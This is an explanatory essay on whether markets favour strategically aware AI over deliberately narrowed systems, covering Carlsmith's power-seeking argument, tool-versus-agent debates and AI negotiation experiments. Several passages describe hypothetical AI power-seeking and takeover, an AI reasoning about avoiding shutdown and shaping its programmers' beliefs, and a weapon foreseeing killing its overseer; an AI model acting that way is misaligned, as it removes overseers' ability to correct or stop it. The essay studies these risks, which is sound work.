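# Commercial incentives to deploy strategically aware AI rather than deliberately narrowed systems

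## What does it mean to say the market favours strategically aware AI?

Commercial incentives to deploy strategically aware AI are the pressures that lead firms, governments and other buyers to choose AI systems that understand how power works over systems whose makers have deliberately limited them. These pressures matter in the long-running debate about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, because one safety proposal is to build systems that lack the understanding they would need to plan a bid for power. A common reply is that such systems would sell badly, because customers have rivals to beat, officials to persuade and markets to read, and will pay for AI that can help. If so, more dangerous systems would outsell safer ones. Otherwise, buyers could get most of what they want from AI without this particular risk.

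### Planning, power and the six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a careful version of the claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The claim concerns systems that combine three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power in today's world when done well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system need not be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller programs, as long as together they come close to automating the task in full.

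Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. For example, a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it has a picture of which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks the actions whose outcomes score well by some standard. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm. A system counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a planner in this sense, but a thermostat is not. A system that only answers questions can also be one. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, because producing a plan is different from choosing one's outputs in order to reach a goal.

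An AI system is strategically aware if it plans using a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and resources. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could answer both questions about as well as a human can, and would use the same understanding when making plans. AlphaGo fails the test because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith tentatively judges that self-driving cars fail too. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route planning on a limited map of the world with short-range predictions of what others on the road would do.

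The condition about use in planning matters more now than it did in 2021. Any current chatbot can answer either question sensibly, so it clearly has the knowledge, but that doesn't show that the knowledge shapes what it does when given a task. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith divided the requirement into the ability to plan, behaviour that planning actually drives, enough consistency to carry out a plan, and a search over plans that includes illicit ways to gain power. He added conditions on what the system cares about and how far ahead. He judged that existing AI agents, which take many steps toward a goal with limited human direction, already met many of these conditions.

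Carlsmith calls a system with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system. These concepts have imprecise boundaries, and he names confusion about ideas such as agency as one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

That argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: (1) it will become feasible and affordable to build APS systems (Possibility); (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (Incentives); (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so and still look attractive to deploy (Alignment Difficulty); (4) some deployed systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways (Power-Seeking); (5) this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control (Disempowerment);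 and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe). The Incentives premise links the ability to build these systems to their actual use. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so any doubt about incentives lowers the probability of the whole argument, which he put at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. Thorstad's criticism focuses on Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. He also sketches ways to resist Possibility, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, but his opening survey of objections includes none to Incentives.

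### Incentives without demand

Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly, and a reader who takes it to mean customer demand will misjudge the evidence. In his example, people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. There are then incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for a fire-resistant one. A cheap fireproof wood would remove the incentive without changing what customers want.

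Carlsmith describes three ways such incentives could arise for AI. The first is usefulness, because planning and strategic awareness make it easier to do jobs people want done, such as running a business against competitors. The second is that the most efficient way to build a product may be to train a system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it, even if the product itself doesn't need that picture. The third is that planning and strategic awareness could emerge as by-products of sophistication in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, and be hard to prevent. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems had no special advantage at the tasks people care about.

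So the market could favour strategically aware AI even if no customer is looking for strategic awareness. Each route needs different evidence. A survey in which no customer asked for a system that understands power would be strong evidence against the usefulness route, but almost no evidence against the other two. The price of a narrow model compared with a general one is relevant to the technique route, but has little to do with what customers value.

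### Four things a system may understand

The phrase "strategic awareness" also leaves unclear what the system is aware of. Take an AI agent that buys packaging for a supermarket chain. It needs a model of its task, including carton sizes, prices, delivery dates and warehouse stock. It will probably do better if it also has a model of rivals and counterparties, including a supplier's costs, the lowest price the supplier would accept, and who else is bidding for the same cartons. It might have a model of institutions and power, including what competition law forbids, which official sets import quotas, and how a buyer that controlled the region's only paper mill could dictate terms to everyone else. And it might have a model of its own situation and its overseers, which would include the facts that it is a program on a server, that a manager approves contracts above a certain sum, that a well-judged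 message could change the manager's mind, and that somebody could shut it down.

Customers clearly pay for AI that has a model of the task, since an AI product without one is useless. Demand for AI with some grasp of counterparties is nearly as easy to show. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press article from PYMNTS, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale on supplier contracts with binding terms. The advantage it describes is that the agents handle more deals than any human team could, so it is better evidence that firms will pay for AI that bargains than that they will pay for AI that understands its opponents deeply. Still, understanding opponents seems to be part of bargaining well. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that in a contest between AI negotiators organised by MIT researchers,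 the agent with the best all-round results worked through the counterpart's priorities before making an offer. It also worked through its own goals, trade-offs and possible concessions, so its results can't be attributed to attention to the other side alone.

The argument about risk depends on the kinds of understanding that buyers are least likely to ask for. An agent cannot identify more money, computing power or authority as useful steps unless its plans represent what these would do, and it cannot plan around its overseers unless it represents them. Carlsmith's test covers both kinds of understanding. Its question about computing power tests whether the system has a model of power, and its question about being switched off tests whether the system has a model of its own situation.

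*Big-picture strategic awareness*, a page from the online reference work Arbital that Carlsmith credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an earlier account of that second kind of understanding. It describes an AI that grasps that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents it can model, and that the wider world can matter to its goals. According to the page, a goal-directed system that understands this much would by default start reasoning about how to avoid a shutdown. It could also reason about which beliefs would lead the programmers to shut it down, and how to keep them from forming those beliefs. A purchasing agent could be excellent at its job with much less understanding than this.

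Authors differ over which of these things the term should cover. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out five levels of what AI researchers call situational awareness and calls the fourth "strategic awareness", meaning a system's reasoning about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. A purchasing agent that understood every source of power in the packaging trade but nothing about itself would have no strategic awareness by that definition, though it would have a good part of it by Carlsmith's. The claim that customers want strategic awareness is much easier to defend in Carlsmith's sense than in the narrower one.

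A single scale may be the wrong way to measure awareness. *Just aware enough* (2026) treats awareness as a matter of degree, covering how a system registers and responds to its environment, other agents and itself, and proposes comparing systems by their "profiles" of awareness. Profiles suit the commercial question better because a customer can want a lot of one kind of awareness and have no use for another.

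Whether an AI that models counterparties will also model power and its overseers is a separate empirical question. Suppliers and managers are both people with beliefs and interests, so skill at reasoning about suppliers might carry over to managers, but it might also stay limited to what the AI was trained on. Good sales of AI negotiators would not establish whether the skill carries over.

### Ways to narrow a system

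A developer who wants to sell something short of an APS system can limit it in several ways, the oldest of which is to restrict its subject matter. Carlsmith names translation and protein classification among the tasks that do not seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he was writing about. A dedicated translation program can produce excellent translations without modelling who holds power over whom.

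Developers can also keep a system broad but try to remove some of its knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or weaken its hacking skills relative to its other abilities. At the time, the company was limiting the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and wanted to test its safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview across the board, so the deliberate reduction may explain only part of the difference in hacking skill.

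Developers can also limit a system's horizon, meaning how far ahead it plans or how much it takes on before it stops. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes software, can change code only in the repository (the project's store of code) where it received the task, and it opens exactly one pull request, a proposed set of changes, per task. Microsoft lists these restrictions under "known limitations", so they may reflect engineering constraints as much as caution. They also limit the size of the job, which is not quite the same as limiting what the system cares about. Carlsmith discusses that stricter limit under the name myopia. A planner concerned only with near-term results has little time to acquire power and use it. In the later essay, Carlsmith finds no strong argument that AI with a truly unbounded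 horizon would be commercially useful, though he thinks a job like helping a company grow over five years probably needs a fairly long one.

Finally, a developer can limit a system's freedom to act. Google's *The new era of browsing*, a product announcement from January 2026, introduces an "auto browse" feature for Chrome that compares hotel prices, fills in forms and puts goods in a shopping cart. Before making a purchase or posting on social media, it pauses for the user to confirm the step or complete it themselves. Tool AI is the most limited case, since it supplies information or advice and leaves every action to a person.

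A system's ability, freedom to act and understanding can be limited separately. AlphaGo has superhuman skill but no strategic awareness. A thermostat acts without asking permission and understands nothing. An adviser that only answers questions could understand power thoroughly without ever having access to a bank account. Auto browse runs on Gemini 3, which Google called its most intelligent model, and pausing before a purchase does not reduce that model's understanding. Neither does limiting Copilot to a single pull request reduce its understanding. Of these four products, only the dedicated translation program lacks strategic awareness because of how its makers built it, and that would not be true of a translation service that ran on a general-purpose language model. The popularity of products like auto browse is therefore evidence of how much independence customers will pay for, but poor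 evidence that they would turn down strategic awareness.

### The buyer's comparison

A buyer who can choose between a strategic system and a narrowed one has to weigh several things at once, and it helps to write them in one line. The buyer prefers the strategic system when

V > C + M + sL

Here V is the extra value of the strategic system to the buyer, compared with the narrowed one. C is its extra price and running cost. M is the cost of the extra supervision it needs, such as staff who check its work. L is the extra expected harm from it to everybody, and s is the share of that harm that the buyer bears, between 0 and 1. The inequality only sets out how these terms combine, so it can't be used to predict anything until somebody fills in the numbers.

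Suppose the supermarket chain is choosing between two purchasing agents for the coming year. The strategic agent would save it $100,000 more on contracts, but costs $20,000 more to license and run and $30,000 more to supervise. It also carries an extra 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $20 million in all, perhaps by drawing suppliers into an illegal arrangement that raises food prices across a region. L is therefore 1 per cent of $20 million, or $200,000. If the chain expects to bear a tenth of the damage through fines and lost custom, s is 0.1. The right-hand side comes to $20,000 + $30,000 + (0.1 × $200,000) = $70,000. This is less than the $100,000 saving, so the chain buys the strategic agent.

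The remaining nine-tenths of the expected harm, 180, falls on people who had no part in the decision. If the chain had to bear all of the expected harm, the right-hand side would be 250 and the narrowed agent would be clearly better for the chain. With these figures, the two sides are equal at s = 0.25, and above that the chain does better with the narrowed agent. Liability law and insurance mainly affect s. Better monitoring tools would lower M, and would also lower L if they caught disasters early.

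The flammable tables fit the same inequality, with a negative C. Narrowing a general model that the developer already sells in bulk may take extra work, which would make the strategic system cheaper. Suppose V is 0, so the chain gains nothing from strategic awareness, and the strategic agent costs 60 less than the narrowed one. With M and sL as before, the right-hand side is −60 + 30 + 20 = −10. The chain still buys the strategic agent, because 0 is greater than −10. An observer who saw only the sale could wrongly conclude that the chain wanted strategic awareness.

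This calculation fits less well when strategic awareness is an unintended by-product of sophistication, because the buyer, and even the developer, may not know the system has it. A buyer who doesn't know leaves out L, and also M, since they won't pay for supervision against a hazard they haven't noticed.

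## Why would buyers pay for systems that understand rivals, institutions and power?

The main argument for the incentives premise is that many of the jobs people most want done depend on other people, who have their own interests and power, so V, the extra value in the buyer's comparison, is often large.

### Jobs that depend on other people

Carlsmith starts with planning. An organisation that launches a product, runs a series of experiments or fights an election has few chances to learn by trial and error, since each attempt is expensive and circumstances keep changing. It helps to use a model of how actions lead to outcomes to choose an action before taking any. Planning also helps with the smaller jobs inside these large ones, such as gathering information, talking to the people affected and dividing up a budget. An AI that couldn't plan would be of limited use for any of this work.

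Carlsmith connects strategic awareness with a basic ability to understand a situation, deal with other agents and notice which routes to an objective are open. A company with a new medicine to sell, for example, has to satisfy a regulator, persuade insurers to pay, and expect a response from the firm whose drug it would displace. A planner that accounts for what each of them wants and can do will probably produce a better plan than one that treats approval as paperwork and assumes the rival's price won't change. Carlsmith expects demand for strategic awareness wherever people pursue business, military or political objectives strategically, because planning there includes recognising and using sources of power.

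An AI can be useful in this way without acting for itself. Carlsmith points out that even a system that only predicts events might predict better by planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Carlsmith is also wary of his own argument. People plan with a broad picture of the world, but a machine doing the same job may work differently. He says that claims that an AI will need some capability because humans use it for the task have a "quite poor" track record. Writing complex code and playing the video game StarCraft might have seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things planned at all. Driving seemed to require a lot of general understanding, but the self-driving cars of the time had little.

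That record is evidence against claims that a job *requires* strategic awareness, but the incentives premise doesn't need a claim that strong. A buyer might pay for a system that understands rivals even if a cruder one could do the job, as long as understanding rivals improved the results enough. The record does suggest, however, that V may be small. It is close to zero if a system with no picture of its rivals, or several narrow programs working together, can get nearly the same results. The usefulness argument is therefore a prediction that understanding rivals improves performance, and the size of the improvement may differ a great deal from one job to the next.

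Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, raised a different doubt. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he denies that planning makes a system inherently more useful. AlphaGo plans by simulating how a game might continue, but Garfinkel thinks a version without this ability could play just as well if it had enough games to learn from. He sees the advantage of planning as efficiency, because a planner can use simulated experience instead of real experience, which is slow and expensive to collect. Carlsmith replied that some jobs have no past experience to learn from, such as arriving on a new planet and working out, by a deadline, how to build a car from its unfamiliar materials.

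Whether a job is impossible without planning or just far more expensive makes little difference to a buyer, but the disagreement helps show where strategic systems would be hardest to replace. A retailer that signs thousands of supply contracts a year could train a replacement on its past deals. A company attempting its first hostile takeover has no such record, and its opponents will be trying to surprise it.

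### The person who approves every step

A buyer who wants strategic advice could still leave every decision to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this approach in 2012. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts that he criticised a research group working on AI risk for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. His standard example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. On his account, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation of which action would do best by some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software, and that people should by default picture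 very general AI as a tool.

The writer Gwern Branwen gives an economic reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates today's AI agents. Branwen's first argument is that the person who approves each action becomes the slowest part of the process. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let f be the fraction of the total time that the person takes, and suppose the AI's part becomes k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

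1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

As k grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. If approval takes half the time (f = 0.5), no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. If it takes a tenth (f = 0.1), the limit is ten times as fast.

The fraction f also changes as the AI improves. Suppose a supply contract takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for the manager who approves it. Removing the manager would save a tenth of the time. If a better model does the AI's part in one hour, the contract takes two hours, and removing the manager would double the speed. If the model needs only six minutes, removing the manager would make the process eleven times as fast. The temptation to remove the manager therefore grows as the AI gets faster, even though the manager still takes one hour.

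Branwen finds this pattern in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including mouse slips. Branwen adds that people who supervise machines can lose the skill they need to check them.

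Branwen's two main examples, chess and high-frequency trading, are favourable cases for this argument. A delay of milliseconds costs money in trading, but a supermarket chain that signs a yearly contract for cartons loses little if the manager reads it a few hours later. Buyers can also reduce f without giving up approval. If the manager reads only one contract in ten, the average approval time falls from an hour to six minutes, and the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 to 100. Hiring more managers would let more contracts through at once but would raise M.

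Speed can also make trading errors expensive. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because a firm in that business cannot stay profitable with many people in the loop. Still, a firm that bears such losses itself has a strong reason to keep someone in the loop.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

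Branwen's second argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just report what it has found. Since the agent's options include all of the tool's, its best choice is never worse than the tool's, and it is better whenever acting helps.

This is true of the best possible agent, but a real one has to recognise when to hold back. Branwen accepts this condition and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the supermarket's agent handles 1,000 small contracts. On 900 of them, signing at once saves $10 compared with waiting for the manager, or $9,000 in all. The agent should leave the other 100 alone. If it recognises 95 of these and wrongly signs 5, it beats the tool only if the average mistake costs the chain less than $1,800. That may well be true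 for carton contracts, but not if one of the five broke competition law and brought a large fine.

If the chain bears only a tenth of the cost of each mistake, as in the earlier example, the agent remains the better purchase until the total cost of the average mistake reaches $18,000.

Another weakness in the argument is that it treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. People respond to what a system could do as well as to what it does. A bank may let a program read all its accounts because the program cannot move money. An agent that could move money but normally chooses not to would find it harder to get the same access, so the inability to act can be worth something to a buyer.

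Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine and what to try next learns faster. Random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a passive learner would have nothing to learn from. A system that can try, fail and adjust will eventually learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

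Much of this advantage arises during training. A developer could let a system experiment freely in simulation and then sell it as an adviser that takes no actions. Faster learning is therefore a good reason for developers to train agents, but a weaker reason for customers to let them act.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who credits Branwen's essay with inspiring his views more than anything else, makes a much stronger claim. He argues that once human-level AI agents are possible, they will be able to beat teams of people with AI tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. Chess supports him, but it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a player's blunder harms nobody else. In business, laws and contracts may require a responsible person to approve a decision, so an AI agent may not be allowed to act alone even if it would be faster. Because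 Kokotajlo says "every", a single important competition in which people with tools kept winning would refute his claim, but the incentives premise could still hold if there were many.

### From agency to strategic awareness

All these arguments concern agency, and an agent can have a lot of freedom without understanding power. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

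- It can reach a goal without detailed instructions on how to do so.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It behaves as if its makers designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- It makes connected decisions, or predictions, over a long period.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" describes "significant economic and military incentives" to build systems with more agency, which it associates with four characteristics: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. An agent that decides what a warehouse will need next spring, then orders and pays for it, has all four to a considerable degree, yet it could do the job with only sales records, prices and delivery times. Demand for such agents supports Carlsmith's claim that there will be incentives to build systems that plan, but it doesn't show whether buyers also want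 strategic awareness.

One leads to the other only if the agent's success depends on what people can permit, refuse, pay for or take away, in ways too varied for its maker to write down as rules. A spending limit and a list of approved suppliers cover most of what the warehouse agent needs to know about people, so it doesn't meet this condition. An agent trying to win planning permission for a new warehouse does, because it has to work out who makes the decision, whom they listen to and what a hostile neighbour might do, and no list of rules is likely to cover all that for every town.

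An adviser that takes no actions would need the same understanding. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI whose only task is to find the best plan for achieving some goal. A realistic plan has to stay within the user's resources, including energy, money and social power, and the best plans use those resources well. The AI therefore needs some idea of what social power can achieve. The AI is also one of the user's most valuable resources, and the argument is that having to take this into account pushes tools towards becoming agents. Customers who never allow that may still want the understanding, in which case keeping a person in charge of every action would do little to reduce demand for strategic awareness.

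However, the customer with the warehouse has no obvious use for an AI that understands its own off switch. Garfinkel explains how the customer might get one anyway. If planning develops by itself during training, he expects strategic awareness to be very hard to keep out. If engineers build the planning deliberately, he is less sure that the threatening kinds of awareness are unavoidable, but he still thinks avoiding them would probably be very difficult. His example is a sophisticated autonomous weapon, which has to foresee the important effects of its actions, including people's deaths. It may be hard to build one that can do this but cannot foresee that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from shutting it down.

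Garfinkel was unsure whether powerful planning would develop by itself. He suggested looking for models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. Today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fit that description. But because their developers train them to reason this way, they are better evidence that planning is worthwhile than that it develops by itself.

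### How much goal-directedness do customers want?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether economic pressure favours strongly goal-directed systems. She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The simplest is an ordinary thermostat, and a slightly more capable one also controls the windows. At the far end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at that temperature, even buying research and building a mining empire. Grace calls machines that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything "pseudo-agents". She thinks weak ones, which don't search for novel ways to reach the goal, could do many useful jobs.

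She argues that customers want some goal-directedness because it saves them from working out how to reach an objective. But if strongly goal-directed systems tend to produce bad results whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will notice smaller versions of the problem and choose systems well short of the most goal-directed ones. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market would probably still choose more goal-directedness than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people (s is less than 1).

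Grace's objection threatens the incentives premise less than it seems to. She describes a future in which AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans, consider their comparative advantage and forecast how business will develop, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because nobody designed them to do that. They would probably count as strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, but they lack the drive to use every available source of power. If Grace is right, firms could buy plenty of strategically aware AI and the danger would still be small, because the argument would fail at a later premise.

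Garfinkel makes a similar point with the example of a couch potato, who understands well how people gain power, plans an occasional trip to the gym and then stays at home. Carlsmith agrees that such a person is a strategically aware planner, but notes that a couch potato would do some jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and wonders what the same person would do if other kinds of power became as easy to get. He also doubts that the comparison holds for a system that far outperforms people at science, business or persuasion, which is the kind buyers would pay for.

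Grace also describes a possible future that would count directly against the premise, though she does not predict it. In it, people mostly want systems that transform an input in a known way, as early language models and image generators did, and the few systems that are as agentic as humans remain a small part of the economy.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) give the best reply to Grace in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They accept that an AI can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous, but argue that people will also want things that nobody can currently achieve, such as preventing all diseases. They argue that a system that reliably achieves these things must, almost by definition, use new and strange methods, and they expect many of those methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

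The value of novel solutions doesn't by itself show that buyers would pay for systems that understand power. AlphaGo found moves that surprised expert players without any concept of power outside the board, and a program that discovers an unexpected drug molecule may not need one either. Their argument is more convincing when the obstacle is another person, as in the example they take from Grace of an AI that helps a party win an election. Such a system might place advertisements very effectively and be quite safe. But winning becomes harder once the other party has a similar system, and each improvement on one side creates demand for an improvement on the other.

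The same thing can happen in business. In the earlier example, the supermarket chain's strategic agent saved it $100,000 at a total private cost of $70,000. Suppose the whole saving comes at the expense of a rival chain, because both want the same limited supply of cheap cartons. If the rival has no such agent, buying one leaves the first chain $30,000 better off. If the rival already has one, buying one cancels a $100,000 loss for $70,000, which again leaves the first chain $30,000 better off than not buying. Both chains therefore buy, and each ends up $70,000 worse off than if neither had. Demand for strategic systems could therefore be strong even where they create no value for their buyers as a group, provided that outmanoeuvring a rival is in fact profitable.

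Jenner and Treutlein concede Grace's point that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will turn out badly. They worry about harm that nobody notices, and about safety methods that work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. Customers can't refuse to buy a system because of these dangers unless they discover them in time.

### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Carlsmith gave the incentives premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming APS systems become feasible and affordable by 2070. The eleven reviewers of his report who also estimated it had the same median. Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave the highest figure, 90 per cent. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave 50 per cent, as did two anonymous reviewers, one of whom thought demand for machine learning might slow. Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 20 per cent. In May 2023 the forecasting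 company Good Judgment put the same question to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and their combined estimate was 90 per cent.

The estimates may differ partly because the terms are unclear. Thorstad wanted Carlsmith to clarify agentic planning and how much strategic awareness the argument needs. Lifland also wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, yet his estimate was more than four times Thorstad's.

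Garfinkel gave 80 per cent, as Carlsmith did, but he found the argument from usefulness much less persuasive. He relied mainly on the argument from available techniques, that planners may be the most efficient way to get good performance. His estimate therefore supports the premise in its broad sense, but does not imply that buyers value strategic awareness for its own sake. All these figures date from 2023 or earlier, before companies sold AI agents on a large scale.

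Differing estimates for incentives explain little of the disagreement about the overall danger. Multiplying Carlsmith's six original probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Replacing his 80 per cent for incentives with Thorstad's 20 per cent lowers the result to 1.3 per cent, and replacing it with 90 per cent raises it to 5.8 per cent. The reviewers' estimates for Alignment Difficulty ran from 0.1 to 80 per cent, a far wider range than for incentives. The superforecasters gave incentives a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but their overall estimate was only 1 per cent, largely because they put Disempowerment at 5 per cent and he put it at 40.

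## Do agents that outmanoeuvre their counterparts earn more for their owners?

The closest thing to a direct measurement of V comes from a second-hand market among Anthropic employees. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, gave each a $100 budget, and had its AI model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them over the workplace chat service Slack. Nobody could intervene once trading had started. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

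### What a stronger agent was worth

Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. Anthropic also ran three other versions with the same people and goods, but nobody carried out those deals. One again used only Opus. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between Opus and Haiku users' results shouldn't come from Opus users having better goods or giving better instructions.

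In the mixed markets, Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged between five and six. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

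The average price was $20.05, so having Opus was worth about 13 per cent of the average price to a seller and about 12 per cent to a buyer. A person who made five or six deals would have gained roughly $14 over the week from better prices, plus the value of the two extra deals.

That gain depends on the other side not having Opus too. Anthropic's estimates treat the two effects as adding together, so the expected price of an item is

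P = P₀ + 2.68S − 2.45B

Here P₀ is the price when both agents are Haiku. S is 1 if the seller has Opus and 0 otherwise, and B is the same for the buyer. If only the seller upgrades, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price falls to 23 cents above P₀, so the seller gains 23 cents at the buyer's expense and both have to pay for a stronger model. Neither can safely go back to Haiku unless the other does too, because the one who kept Opus would gain at the other's expense. The two supermarket chains bidding for the same cartons were in the same position.

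An extra deal can benefit both sides, whereas a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The two additional deals per Opus user might have created new value, or Opus agents might have taken them from Haiku users. If better agents found many matches that weaker ones missed, markets with only Opus agents should have produced more deals overall. The real market, which used only Opus agents, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, but it gives no sign that stronger agents increased trade.

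### Would anyone pay for it?

The people who did worse mostly couldn't tell. Anthropic surveyed participants before revealing which model had represented them, and 28 respondents had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. That difference isn't statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 to prefer Opus, but the group was small, so some of them may have noticed a difference. Fairness ratings were almost identical, averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint.

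In the same survey, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs. This is evidence of demand for a service that sells people's unwanted belongings without their having to haggle, but much weaker evidence that people would pay extra for an agent that gets $2.68 more per item, because participants had trouble noticing the difference. The participants were also volunteers who work for an AI company, and they were answering a survey question rather than spending their own money.

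Businesses can see the advantage more easily than individuals can. Anthropic needed 782 deals, in which many of the same items changed hands several times, to estimate these price effects, and someone selling a bike and a few books could not repeat that. A retailer with thousands of supply contracts could randomly assign each one to one of two agents and compare the savings within months. Demand for better negotiators should therefore appear first among firms that trade in volume. Individuals would have to rely on advertising and published tests.

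### Tough instructions and good bargaining

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to bargain aggressively, including one who told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Another participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the difference. Buyers who gave them paid no less than other buyers.

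The choice of model affected the results, but telling the agent to be tough apparently did not. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability, but that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies do affect their agents' performance.

The largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), also found that instructions matter. It analysed well over 100,000 negotiations from the MIT contest, in which entrants wrote instructions for an agent rather than training a better model. The best all-round agent worked through its counterpart's priorities before making an offer. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of whatever there was to divide, but warm agents did better across all the main measures. Expressing gratitude and asking questions were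 both associated with reaching a deal.

Asking questions is friendly, but it also helps a negotiator find out what the other side wants. The contest's results are therefore consistent with the idea that understanding a counterpart helps, but they don't show that outmanoeuvring one does. They also can't distinguish an agent that models the other side's interests from one whose instructions made it polite.

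### A year with a vending machine

Business rivals may lack the reasons office colleagues have to be decent to each other. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models for safety, has run a long series of simulations without those reasons. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a model had to keep a single vending machine stocked and profitable. The best models made money in most runs, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in what the paper calls "meltdown" loops. The paper also presents the task as a test of whether AI can acquire capital, which it would need in many hypothetical disasters.

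Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the harder second version, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. The model searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, sets prices, handles refund demands and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. Some suppliers try to cheat it, honest ones still push for a good price, and even a trusted one can go out of business. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each separately.

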